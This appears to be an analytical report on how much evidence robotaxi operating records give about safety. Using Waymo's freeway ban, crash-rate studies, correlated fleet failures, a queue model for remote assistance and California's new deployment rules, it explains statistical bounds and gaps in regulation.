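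California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, imposed its ban on 11 November and announced it six days later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers deployment and driverless testing on freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It told CBS News that the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

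Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel and to carry passengers on surface streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo has not given a technical cause for the November incursions. The June repair may have missed the original fault, or the cars may have met a kind of closure that the repair did not cover.

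The incidents are rare compared with the half a million trips that Waymo provides each week, but most of those trips provide no evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction. It is also hard to treat three cars in one closure as unrelated cases. The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because it depended partly on whether a worker happened to be in the cars' path.

Several months without an incident after a repair can also be misleading, because a gap of that length can occur even if the repair is ineffective. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the earliest incursion dated in its recall report came five months later. After the repair, a little over four months passed between the return to freeways and the Burlingame incident. The amount of driving also changed, because the service expanded to Austin in September.

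Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had raised the same problem. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse, and updated their software remotely. Four months later, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, according to Digital Trends. A recall's completion rate measures only how many cars have received the update, so a high rate does not show that the update works.

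The DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The conditions the DMV described to CBS News don't include a minimum number of tests or a pass rate. Useful figures would be the number of active closures the repaired cars encountered, how many they handled without help, and how often a specialist had to intervene. Total freeway mileage would be a poor substitute, since most miles contain no closed lane.

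Waymo should also report results separately for closures that its engineers did not use to develop the repair. Software that handles the 13 incidents in the recall report can still misread a new arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. An outside tester could build such layouts on a closed track and send several cars through each one, including at night and in rain.

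## What an operating record can prove, and how shared faults weaken it

Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in June 2026 and went the next four months with no reported entries into closed construction zones. That record puts an upper limit on how often the cars enter such zones. The limit is lower if the cars encountered more closures, but Waymo has not published how many they encountered.

### The bound after a run without failures

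Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of failure, and every mile carries the same small chance *F* of that failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*). If *F* were high, the clean run would have been an unlikely stroke of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *F* that gives the run a chance below 5%, so the highest value left is the one that gives exactly 5%:

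e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05

*Fn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*F* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a fleet drives a million miles without a given failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than three times per million miles. The same calculation applies to other units, such as freeway closures. If Waymo's repaired cars had passed 30 closures and entered none, they could still be entering about one in ten. With no failures in *n* miles or closures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. It rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n* after one failure and 6.3 ÷ *n* after two.

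The formula assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A robotaxi fleet breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions will also fail under realistic ones. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, defends it for this reason and because companies still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

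### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

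That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the corresponding minimum for injuries is a few million miles without one.

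The RAND paper's argument wasn't new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the paper omits two results from aerospace, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost 25 years before. But the RAND paper reached many more people, and its conclusion that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone became a standard point in the debate about driverless cars.

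Larger fleets have since shortened the time needed. At the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February 2026, its cars would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they carry passengers during those miles, so the public takes the risk before there is proof of safety. Waymo also keeps changing its software, and each new release starts with no miles of its own. Even if a release goes to every car, it needs about 16 months at that pace to meet the RAND standard by itself. Engineers who want to count the older miles have to argue that the new release is at least as safe as the old one.

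### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which states how probable each failure rate was before the driving began, and updates it with the driving results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also includes an argument for this approach. In it, someone who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock points out that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without many precautions.

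The choice of prior can decide the answer. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90% confident that the system meets its engineering target. CBI then finds the prior consistent with this statement that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

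A simple case shows how this works. Let *θ* be the confidence, before any driving, that the death rate is so low that it is practically zero. The worst case puts all the remaining probability just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

*θ* ÷ (*θ* + (1 − *θ*) × e^(−*pn*))

For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distance needed to reach 95% confidence is:

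| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 10% | 472 million |

The first row matches the 69 million miles that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares with RAND's 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the 90% figure, so the argument is only as sound as the tests and analysis behind it. If a company's confidence rests on simulations that left out fog, conclusions drawn from the driving record will have the same gap.

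CBI is also much stricter when deaths occur. In another RAND example, the cars drive about five billion miles, with 43 deaths. With the priors that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* assumes, CBI requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods to support the same claim. This is probably because 43 deaths contradict the initial belief that the car was extremely safe, and the worst-case prior contains little other information about the death rate.

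The same reasoning can set the size of each step in a deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which uses safe operation at one stage to justify a prediction about the next. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system is practically free of a certain failure, and know nothing about the failure rate if they are wrong. Before any driving, they can guarantee only a 90% chance of completing the first stage without that failure. After a clean pilot, the worst-case chance of another clean stage of the same length rises to about 97%. For a stage ten times as long, it rises only to about 93%, so a company that expands tenfold after a clean pilot is relying mostly on what it believed before the pilot.

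Any of these methods also requires a record of what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either lets a driving plan go ahead or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish a car that stops needlessly from one that drives into something. They find that even attempts to use such coarse data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

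When the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, even detailed logs can't show what would have happened without the braking, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. The paper acknowledges that the assumption of independent trials is approximate at best, because successive decisions by one car are related.

### What the crash-rate studies found

Waymo has by far the largest public record. Three recent comparisons with human drivers cover different amounts of it:

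| Source of the comparison | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas | Drivers on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 50 million from 2021 to 2024, in four metropolitan areas | Police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles of driving in those areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
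| Insurance claims | 25.3 million, in four cities | All human drivers, and drivers of recent models | Against all drivers, 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

The insurance figures come from a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with recent vehicle models, which have better safety equipment.

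Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while its cars had about three, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Waymo reports no such crash in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three the true rate there should be below 3 ÷ 67.1, or about 0.045 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.15, so the reduction should be at least 70%.

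The count may not be zero. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), fewer than 1% of the 186 crashes Waymo reported in Los Angeles County this year caused a suspected serious injury, which could mean one crash. If that crash happened before July and belongs in the count, the bound rises to 0.07 per million miles, still less than half the human rate.

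### How the comparison group changes the result

Robotaxi companies reported even light scrapes to NHTSA during those years, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. To account for this mismatch, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, IIHS, 2026) read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo driving without a human at the wheel.

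Those 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The interval covers only chance variation, not errors in judging which crashes people would have reported, although the team counted every "maybe" against Waymo to be cautious.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but two crashes in about half a million miles are too few to support any conclusion.

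In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on which human driving Waymo is compared with. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS averages over an urban area that includes Oakland and other quieter places. IIHS therefore compares Waymo's downtown driving with easier driving elsewhere, which may explain why it finds a smaller reduction.

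Even without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. But the allowance matters for other claims. Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury, based on 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. Without the allowance, the difference is about 510 crashes.

About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which makes an injury less likely and the injury figures look better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. That is a good answer, though it doesn't show how much the empty cars affected the injury figure.

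Some of the detailed results are weaker than the totals. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the true rate may be no lower. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, too few to say whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger dataset has nine crashes that injured a cyclist, against a benchmark of 65.

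All three comparisons use mileage that Waymo supplied, so an error in that mileage would affect them all. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes per mile. It also covers companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion and recommends requiring companies to report their miles by month, place and type of operation.

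Changes in reporting rules can also distort trends over time. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six this year. However, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025, which accounts for part of the fall.

### Deaths and rare conditions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but they weren't free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and says Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. A comparison with human crash involvement still has to count them, because the human figures include drivers who weren't at fault.

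For a rough local comparison, human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate they would have had about six in the distance Waymo drove. When six are expected, two or fewer will occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Waymo's record on deaths is therefore promising but not yet conclusive, and Waymo likewise says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

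The record contains even less information about degraded inputs. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in the rain. If one mile in a thousand was in dense fog, that would be about 271,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the rule of three would allow a true rate as high as 11 per million miles, almost three times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in all conditions.

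Researchers outside the company make the same reservation. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that automated vehicles are probably a good deal safer than human drivers in most conditions, but he limited that claim to the places and conditions where companies let them operate today. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snow, so neither its own data nor the human data it uses for comparison includes driving in snow. Its analysis also covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeway closures that led to California's ban.

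An average can also hide a specific danger. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Koopman lists "risk hot-spots" among the threats to arguments based on mileage. Examples include negligent driving and a shift of risk from one group of people to another. A fleet that prevents hundreds of intersection crashes would still have an excellent overall record if it drove past stopped school buses.

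### Why 800 cars in one blackout are not 800 trials

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes happened independently. This is reasonable for most collisions, since a crash in Phoenix on Monday has little to do with one in Atlanta on Friday. But during a blackout, many cars meet the same condition with the same software and wait for the same remote agents, so it is not reasonable to treat their crashes as independent.

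Suppose each of 800 cars has a 10% chance of stalling in a blackout. If they stall independently, about 80 will stall each time, and the number will rarely fall outside 63 to 97. Suppose instead that the remote assistance centre fails in one blackout out of ten, stalling all 800 cars, and that no cars stall in the other nine. Each car's chance of stalling is still 10%, and the average is still 80. A city could cope with the first fleet fairly easily, but the second would sometimes block its streets completely.

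After nine blackouts without a stall, the second fleet would look perfect. Engineers who counted each car in each blackout as a trial would have 7,200 successes and no failures, and the rule of three would give them an upper bound of about one stall in 2,400. The true rate is one in ten. Because the cars share a fault, each blackout is a single trial, and the engineers have observed only nine.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the cars' outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The number of independent trials that *m* cars in one event are worth is:

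*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 800 cars provide about ten independent trials in one event. With a correlation of 0.01, they provide 89. Adding more cars barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.1 a fleet of any size provides at most ten independent trials per event.

The 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout therefore give a great deal of evidence about that evening, such as which junctions caused trouble and how waiting times grew. They give very little evidence about how often this would happen, so engineers need more blackouts, or realistic substitutes, to estimate the chance of a bad outcome in the next one.

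### Counting city-years

For failures that affect a whole city, a better unit of exposure is the city-year, which is one city with the service for one year. If fifteen cities each go a year without a city-wide failure, the record covers 15 city-years. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 per city-year. At that rate, each city would have a city-wide failure about once every five years, and there would be about three a year across all fifteen.

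So the cars might drive more than 200 million miles in a year without a failure, and the failure rate could still be quite high. To show that the rate is below one per hundred city-years, Waymo would need 300 city-years without a failure, or 20 years in fifteen cities. It could not claim a clean record anyway, because San Francisco had two large stoppages, in December 2025 and July 2026. Two failures in 15 city-years would raise the upper bound on the rate to 0.42 per city-year.

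Even this count may be too high. If all fifteen cities receive the same software update on the same day, they count as one trial for a fault in that update. For such faults, the number of updates released safely is a better measure than the number of cities. A regional power cut, by contrast, tests only the cities it reaches, and most city-years include no severe power cut.

The best unit for measuring experience with a particular hazard is therefore one occurrence of that hazard. If Waymo's changes work in the next large San Francisco blackout, that single success will be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 95% of blackouts. To show at the same confidence that the chance of failure is below 10%, the company would need 29 blackouts without a failure. No city will wait for that many, so most of the evidence has to come from exercises and simulations. Importance sampling can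 make simulated blackouts more common, but it can't reveal a shared fault that the engineers left out of the model.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in nuclear power and other industries have long had to estimate how often a shared cause will defeat a backup. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of each channel, such as a sensor or a computer, into those that affect it alone and those that affect every channel at once. The shared fraction is called *β*. If each channel fails with probability *Q*, then two channels fail together with a probability of about:

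*βQ* + ((1 − *β*) × *Q*)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both channels, and the second is the probability that they fail separately. In the earlier example of a camera and a lidar, *Q* was 0.001, and the probability of losing both was one in a million without a shared cause. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. They add up to about 51 in a million, so losing both channels is about 51 times as likely as it would be without the shared cause.

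The model shows which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the system | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| A third channel with the same shared cause | 50 |
| Each of the two channels ten times as reliable, still 5% shared | 5 |
| Shared fraction cut from 5% to 1% | 11 |

When a shared cause disables two channels, a third adds almost no protection, because the same cause disables it too. Making each channel ten times as reliable reduces joint failures only tenfold, whereas the reduction would be a hundredfold if the two channels failed independently. Using different kinds of sensor, separate power supplies or separate staff reduces the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

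The weak point is *β*. Developers can estimate it from the share of one channel's failures in which the other channel also failed, but they need many failures to do so. If a lidar has failed 20 times and the camera was working each time, then by the rule of three, the shared fraction could still be as high as about 15%. A company that assumes independence because it has never seen a joint failure would expect one per million, when the true rate could be as high as 150 per million.

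The model also averages over time. If fog is the shared cause, the 51 in a million is an average over the whole year, but nearly all of the joint failures occur on foggy days, when many cars in the same city may lose both sensors at once. To estimate how many cars might stop together, an operator needs the probability of joint failure in fog and the number of cars driving in it, not just the yearly average.

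Channels can be groups of people as well as machines. In the December blackout, remote assistance and the first-responder hotline behaved much more like one channel than two.

### A queue for remote assistance

The following model is illustrative and does not reconstruct the blackout. It has 70 agents, about as many as Waymo had on duty in February 2026. Each request takes an agent one minute. After receiving an answer, a car drives for three minutes before it reaches another dark signal and sends another request.

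With no waiting, each car makes one request every four minutes. The agents can answer 70 requests a minute, so they can keep up with 4 × 70 = 280 cars. With fewer cars, random bunching of requests would still cause some short waits, but with more than 280, a lasting queue forms.

Now suppose 800 cars are affected. The agents still answer 70 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes. Three of those minutes are driving and one is the answer, which leaves 7.4 minutes of waiting each time. In general, once the agents are overloaded:

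wait = affected cars ÷ agents × minutes per request − (minutes per request + minutes of driving)

At any moment 210 of the 800 cars would be driving and the other 590 would be standing still, including 70 that were receiving an answer. Every stop would last more than eight minutes. The effect of other numbers is:

| Affected cars | Available agents | Cars per agent | Wait for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
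| 200 | 70 | 2.9 | Little or none |
| 400 | 70 | 5.7 | 1.7 minutes |
| 800 | 70 | 11.4 | 7.4 minutes |
| 800 | 140 | 5.7 | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,600 | 140 | 11.4 | 7.4 minutes |
| 800 | 50 | 16 | 12 minutes |

In the formula, the waiting time depends on the number of affected cars per available agent, not on the size of the fleet. A company with 800 cars in one city could be overwhelmed if they all meet dark signals, while a company with 4,000 cars in eleven cities may have no trouble when 200 of them do. The last row shows why only available agents count, since 20 of the 70 might be busy with requests from other cities. Doubling both the fleet and the staff in one city leaves the waiting time unchanged, so hiring in proportion to growth doesn't fix an existing weakness.

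Faster answers would shorten the wait more than less frequent requests. If agents took 30 seconds instead of a minute, the wait for 800 cars would fall from 7.4 minutes to 2.2. If the cars instead drove six minutes between requests, it would fall only to 4.4. Without more or faster agents, the queue would disappear only if the cars drove for more than ten minutes between requests. Waymo's change after the blackout, which lets cars cross dark junctions in a marked area without asking, could make requests that infrequent.

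The model seems to overestimate the long stops in December. It would produce about 3,850 in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service, but Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in eleven hours. The 829 cars weren't all in the area at once, and many evidently crossed dark junctions without sending a request. An outside analyst who had the number of requests and the answer times for each minute of that evening could replace the assumed values and calculate how many cars the service could support.

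### How many stopped cars block a street network

The harm caused by waiting robotaxis depends on where they stop and for how long. If 300 vehicles an hour use a lane, a robotaxi that blocks it for two minutes holds up about ten of them. If it blocks the lane for the 8.4 minutes in the queue model, it holds up 42, in a line more than 300 metres long. That line can extend through the junction behind it and stop traffic on the cross street, so a wait four times as long can do more than four times the harm.

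Simulations of idealised street networks give a rough idea of when separate blockages combine to block a whole city. The standard experiment is to close junctions at random in a large square grid of streets and check whether a route across it remains. The grid breaks into isolated patches when about 41% of the junctions are closed. If streets are closed instead of junctions, the threshold is 50%.

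The number of stopped robotaxis needed to break up a road network depends on how many it takes to close a junction, and on a narrow street one can be enough. Imagine a district with 1,000 junctions and the 590 stationary cars from the queue model. If one car could close a junction and no two stopped at the same one, they would close 59% of the junctions and split the network into disconnected parts. If closing a junction took four cars, one on each approach, the same fleet could close at most 147 junctions, or about 15%, and drivers could still cross the district by detours.

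Junction closures obstruct emergency services long before they split the road network into disconnected parts. Suppose a fire engine has to pass ten junctions and 5% of all junctions are closed at random. Its direct route has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being clear, so it would have to turn back or go round on about four trips in ten. With 15% closed, that rises to about eight in ten. The crew may find another way, but only if they know which junctions are blocked before they reach them.

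Real streets differ from a random grid in ways that mostly make matters worse. Robotaxis tend to stop where traffic is heaviest, often on the streets that fire engines use. Bridges and one-way streets leave fewer detours, and human drivers stuck behind the stopped cars also block the road. A fire engine can sometimes squeeze past a car that blocks ordinary traffic, though. A useful simulation for a particular city would therefore need its street map, the locations of its fire stations and the places where the company's cars have stopped, and it would report how many minutes each fire engine lost.

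## What evidence regulators and standards require as deployment grows

In California, a company must test a robotaxi for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it may test without one. It must then test for another 50,000 miles without a driver before it can apply to open a commercial service. Waymo's fleet, at its February 2026 pace, drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. A pilot of 50 cars, each driven as much as a Waymo, would cover that distance in less than a week.

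If a failure never occurs in about 50,000 miles of driving, the rule of three puts its rate below one in about 17,000 miles, with 95% confidence. That is enough driving to catch frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence about injuries or blackouts. That evidence has to come from the other documents a company files.

California's DMV set these requirements on 28 April 2026 in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The new rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi services unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

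The table compares what the DMV requires of a robotaxi company at three points:

| | First commercial permit | Expansion | After a serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driving | 50,000 driverless miles, after 50,000 with a safety driver | 25,000 miles, with or without a safety driver | No set amount |
| Safety argument | Description of the safety case | Description of an updated safety case | Data on how the company has corrected the deficiencies |
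| Emergency response | Certified response times | Certified again | No separate test |
| Fleet size | May appear in the safety case | No application needed for more cars of an approved model | DMV can reduce the fleet in an area |

### The first permit

The California DMV's press release announcing the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says companies must prepare a structured safety case. The legal text requires them to submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence. Companies do not have to include the underlying test results in the initial submission, but the DMV may request more information, including those results, and consult outside experts.

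The safety case must cover five subjects: malfunctions, hazards that arise when equipment works as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The company must follow "relevant standards and best practices", but the rules don't specify which ones. The list of required contents does not include common-cause failure. A company could discuss it under malfunctions or operations, and a careful reviewer would ask about it.

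The company must give the average and maximum delay between its cars and its remote assistants, and describe how it tested that operations can tolerate those delays. It must also describe how it tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example through simulations or tabletop exercises. The description "may include" the expected size of the fleet, but doesn't have to. A company can therefore meet the requirement on incident response tests by explaining that it holds exercises, without reporting how many cars it assumed or what went wrong.

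The company must list the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, such as fog, snow, wet roads or construction zones. It must also explain how a car detects weather bad enough to require a safe stop, and what the car does when it leaves its operating conditions. The rules don't specify a visibility distance, rainfall rate or number of trials for any of these conditions.

The mileage rule has a similar gap. Cars must complete their test miles "throughout" the intended ODD, which includes weather, but no minimum applies to any one condition. A company could drive 49,000 miles in sunshine and 1,000 in rain. The rule for heavy trucks is stricter. It requires 500,000 miles for each phase and testing in all conditions in which the truck is intended to operate.

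### Remote assistance and emergency calls

Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies applying for a permit or an expansion in California have had to certify that they staff a dedicated telephone line well enough to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as directed. California had no 30-second standard before the blackout in December 2025, when one caller waited 53 minutes.

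The certification doesn't specify how many calls the line must handle at once. A company could measure its response time on an ordinary day, when one or two officials call, and the result would not show what happens when thirty call in an hour. The 30-second limit also applies only to answering the call, and there is no limit on how long the company may take to clear the street.

Emergency officials can now also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. According to the press release, cars already inside must leave. The legal text gives the company two minutes to instruct its fleet but sets no deadline for the cars to get out. A car can't comply if it has a flat battery, has lost its connection or is stuck behind another robotaxi. City officials need to say they want to use the system well before an emergency, because a company then has up to 30 business days, or about six weeks, to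 supply the necessary contact details.

The press release also says the rules require access to manual override systems. But under the legal text, the duty to let police and firefighters move a car with a manual override applies only if the car has one.

The rules for remote assistance deal mainly with the individual agent. Each agent needs a valid driving licence and may answer only the kinds of request the company has trained and certified them to handle. The company must explain how it decides the number of agents to have available, but the DMV sets no ratio of agents to cars and no maximum waiting time. In the queue model described earlier, 70 fully qualified agents would still leave 800 cars waiting more than seven minutes for each answer.

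The company must have a redundant communications network and describe what its cars do if the link fails. Two mobile networks would satisfy a simple reading of this rule, even if both lose power in the same blackout.

### Growth without a new application

A company with a commercial permit must apply to the DMV again before it changes the level of automation, adds a new type of road, area or vehicle model, changes its operating days or hours, raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. It doesn't have to apply again to add more cars of the same model, so it can expand from 50 cars to 800 on the same streets without driving the extra 25,000 test miles or updating its safety case. It also doesn't have to apply again to install new software on an approved car, unless the software brings one of the other changes.

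Companies must report more about the size of their fleets during driverless testing than during commercial service. A company that tests without drivers must identify each car to the DMV, apply to add more, and tell local authorities how many cars it will test. When it moves to commercial service, it must tell those authorities the operating conditions, roads, start date and hours, but no longer the number of cars. Cities therefore lose their right to this figure at the stage when the fleet may become large enough to block their streets.

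Waymo's latest expansion in California shows how far a permit can let a company set its own pace. On 14 August 2026 the CPUC allowed Waymo to operate in 18 counties, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The approval lets Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo said that it would expand gradually, guided by its own safety framework. That plan may well be cautious, but a city has to ask Waymo what evidence it will use to decide when to add more cars.

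### The dispute over a fresh attestation

In January 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked companies whether they should file a new "30-day attestation" when they change their operational design domain (ODD) in a way that materially affects passenger safety. Companies already had to file one when they first applied, along with a map of their approved ODD. They also had to update their passenger safety plans when necessary, but no CPUC rule explicitly required a second attestation.

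Waymo opposed the idea. It pointed out that the CPUC introduced the attestation so that a fleet would gain experience on California's roads before carrying passengers. Because an established operator already has that experience, unlike a new company with a new driving system, Waymo considers the requirement unnecessary for "expansions and other incremental modifications".

Waymo is right that a second attestation would partly duplicate the DMV's work. A company that wants to add freeways must already drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Much of its experience also carries over, because a car that recognises cyclists in San Francisco will probably recognise them in San Diego.

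The argument is weaker where the new conditions include hazards the old ones did not, because experience is evidence about the conditions in which a company gained it. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes despite the company's long experience on city streets. Whether a change is "incremental" depends on how much the hazards differ.

However, the proposed attestation would probably not have caught the freeway problem. The earliest incursion in Waymo's recall report came five months after the public service began, so a 30-day trial could easily have ended without one. The attestation also would not have applied to the December blackout, because the ODD had not changed that day. The failure came from the number of cars that needed help at once, and growth in that number does not trigger a rule that applies only when the ODD changes.

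Waymo argued against public disclosure of later changes to a company's operational design domain (ODD) because the DMV already posts a description on its website. That description is enough for someone who wants to know where the cars may drive now, but a fire department planning for next year needs the information before a change takes effect. The DMV's notice to local authorities could provide it if the notice included fleet size.

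### After a serious event

The new rules let the DMV respond to a problem without closing a whole service. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, exclude a type of road or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a person in the car. The press release also lists speed limits, which the legal text doesn't name but allows because its list is open-ended. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

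A narrow restriction is fairer to the company and may help the regulator act sooner. The DMV may also suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving software, and a recall can cover thousands of cars. If a regulator can only stop them all or do nothing, it may wait too long. A freeway restriction lets it keep cars out of the dangerous conditions while the rest of the service keeps running.

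To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules don't set a number of trials or require an outside tester. This flexibility makes sense because a fault in construction zones and an overloaded telephone line need different tests. But the process would be more reliable if the DMV published the test and the pass mark before it saw the results.

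The DMV's new reports on stopped cars will also miss most events like the blackout. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", defined as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. A car that waits for a remote assistant and then drives on does not count, however long it waited. Fewer than 4% of Waymo's stoppages in December would have qualified. The figures are useful for planning tow trucks, but they cannot show how long a fleet blocked the streets.

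If the DMV suspends a permit and later reinstates it, the CPUC has to decide whether the company may carry passengers again. Waymo wants CPUC staff to restore that permission without a further filing in most cases, which would spare the company a second review of the same software fault. This approach would be less suitable after a failure like the one in Wuhan, where a passenger could not reach customer service. The DMV might be satisfied that the cars will drive properly while it is still unclear how the company looks after stranded passengers.

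China took the broader step of freezing new robotaxi permits in 2026. A freeze stops growth even at companies whose cars have had no trouble, which is reasonable if the regulator doesn't know whether they share the fault. By itself, it doesn't affect cars already in service or produce evidence, so its value depends on what investigators find in the meantime and what the regulator asks companies to demonstrate before it issues permits again.

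### Proof for an earthquake and a backup for remote staff

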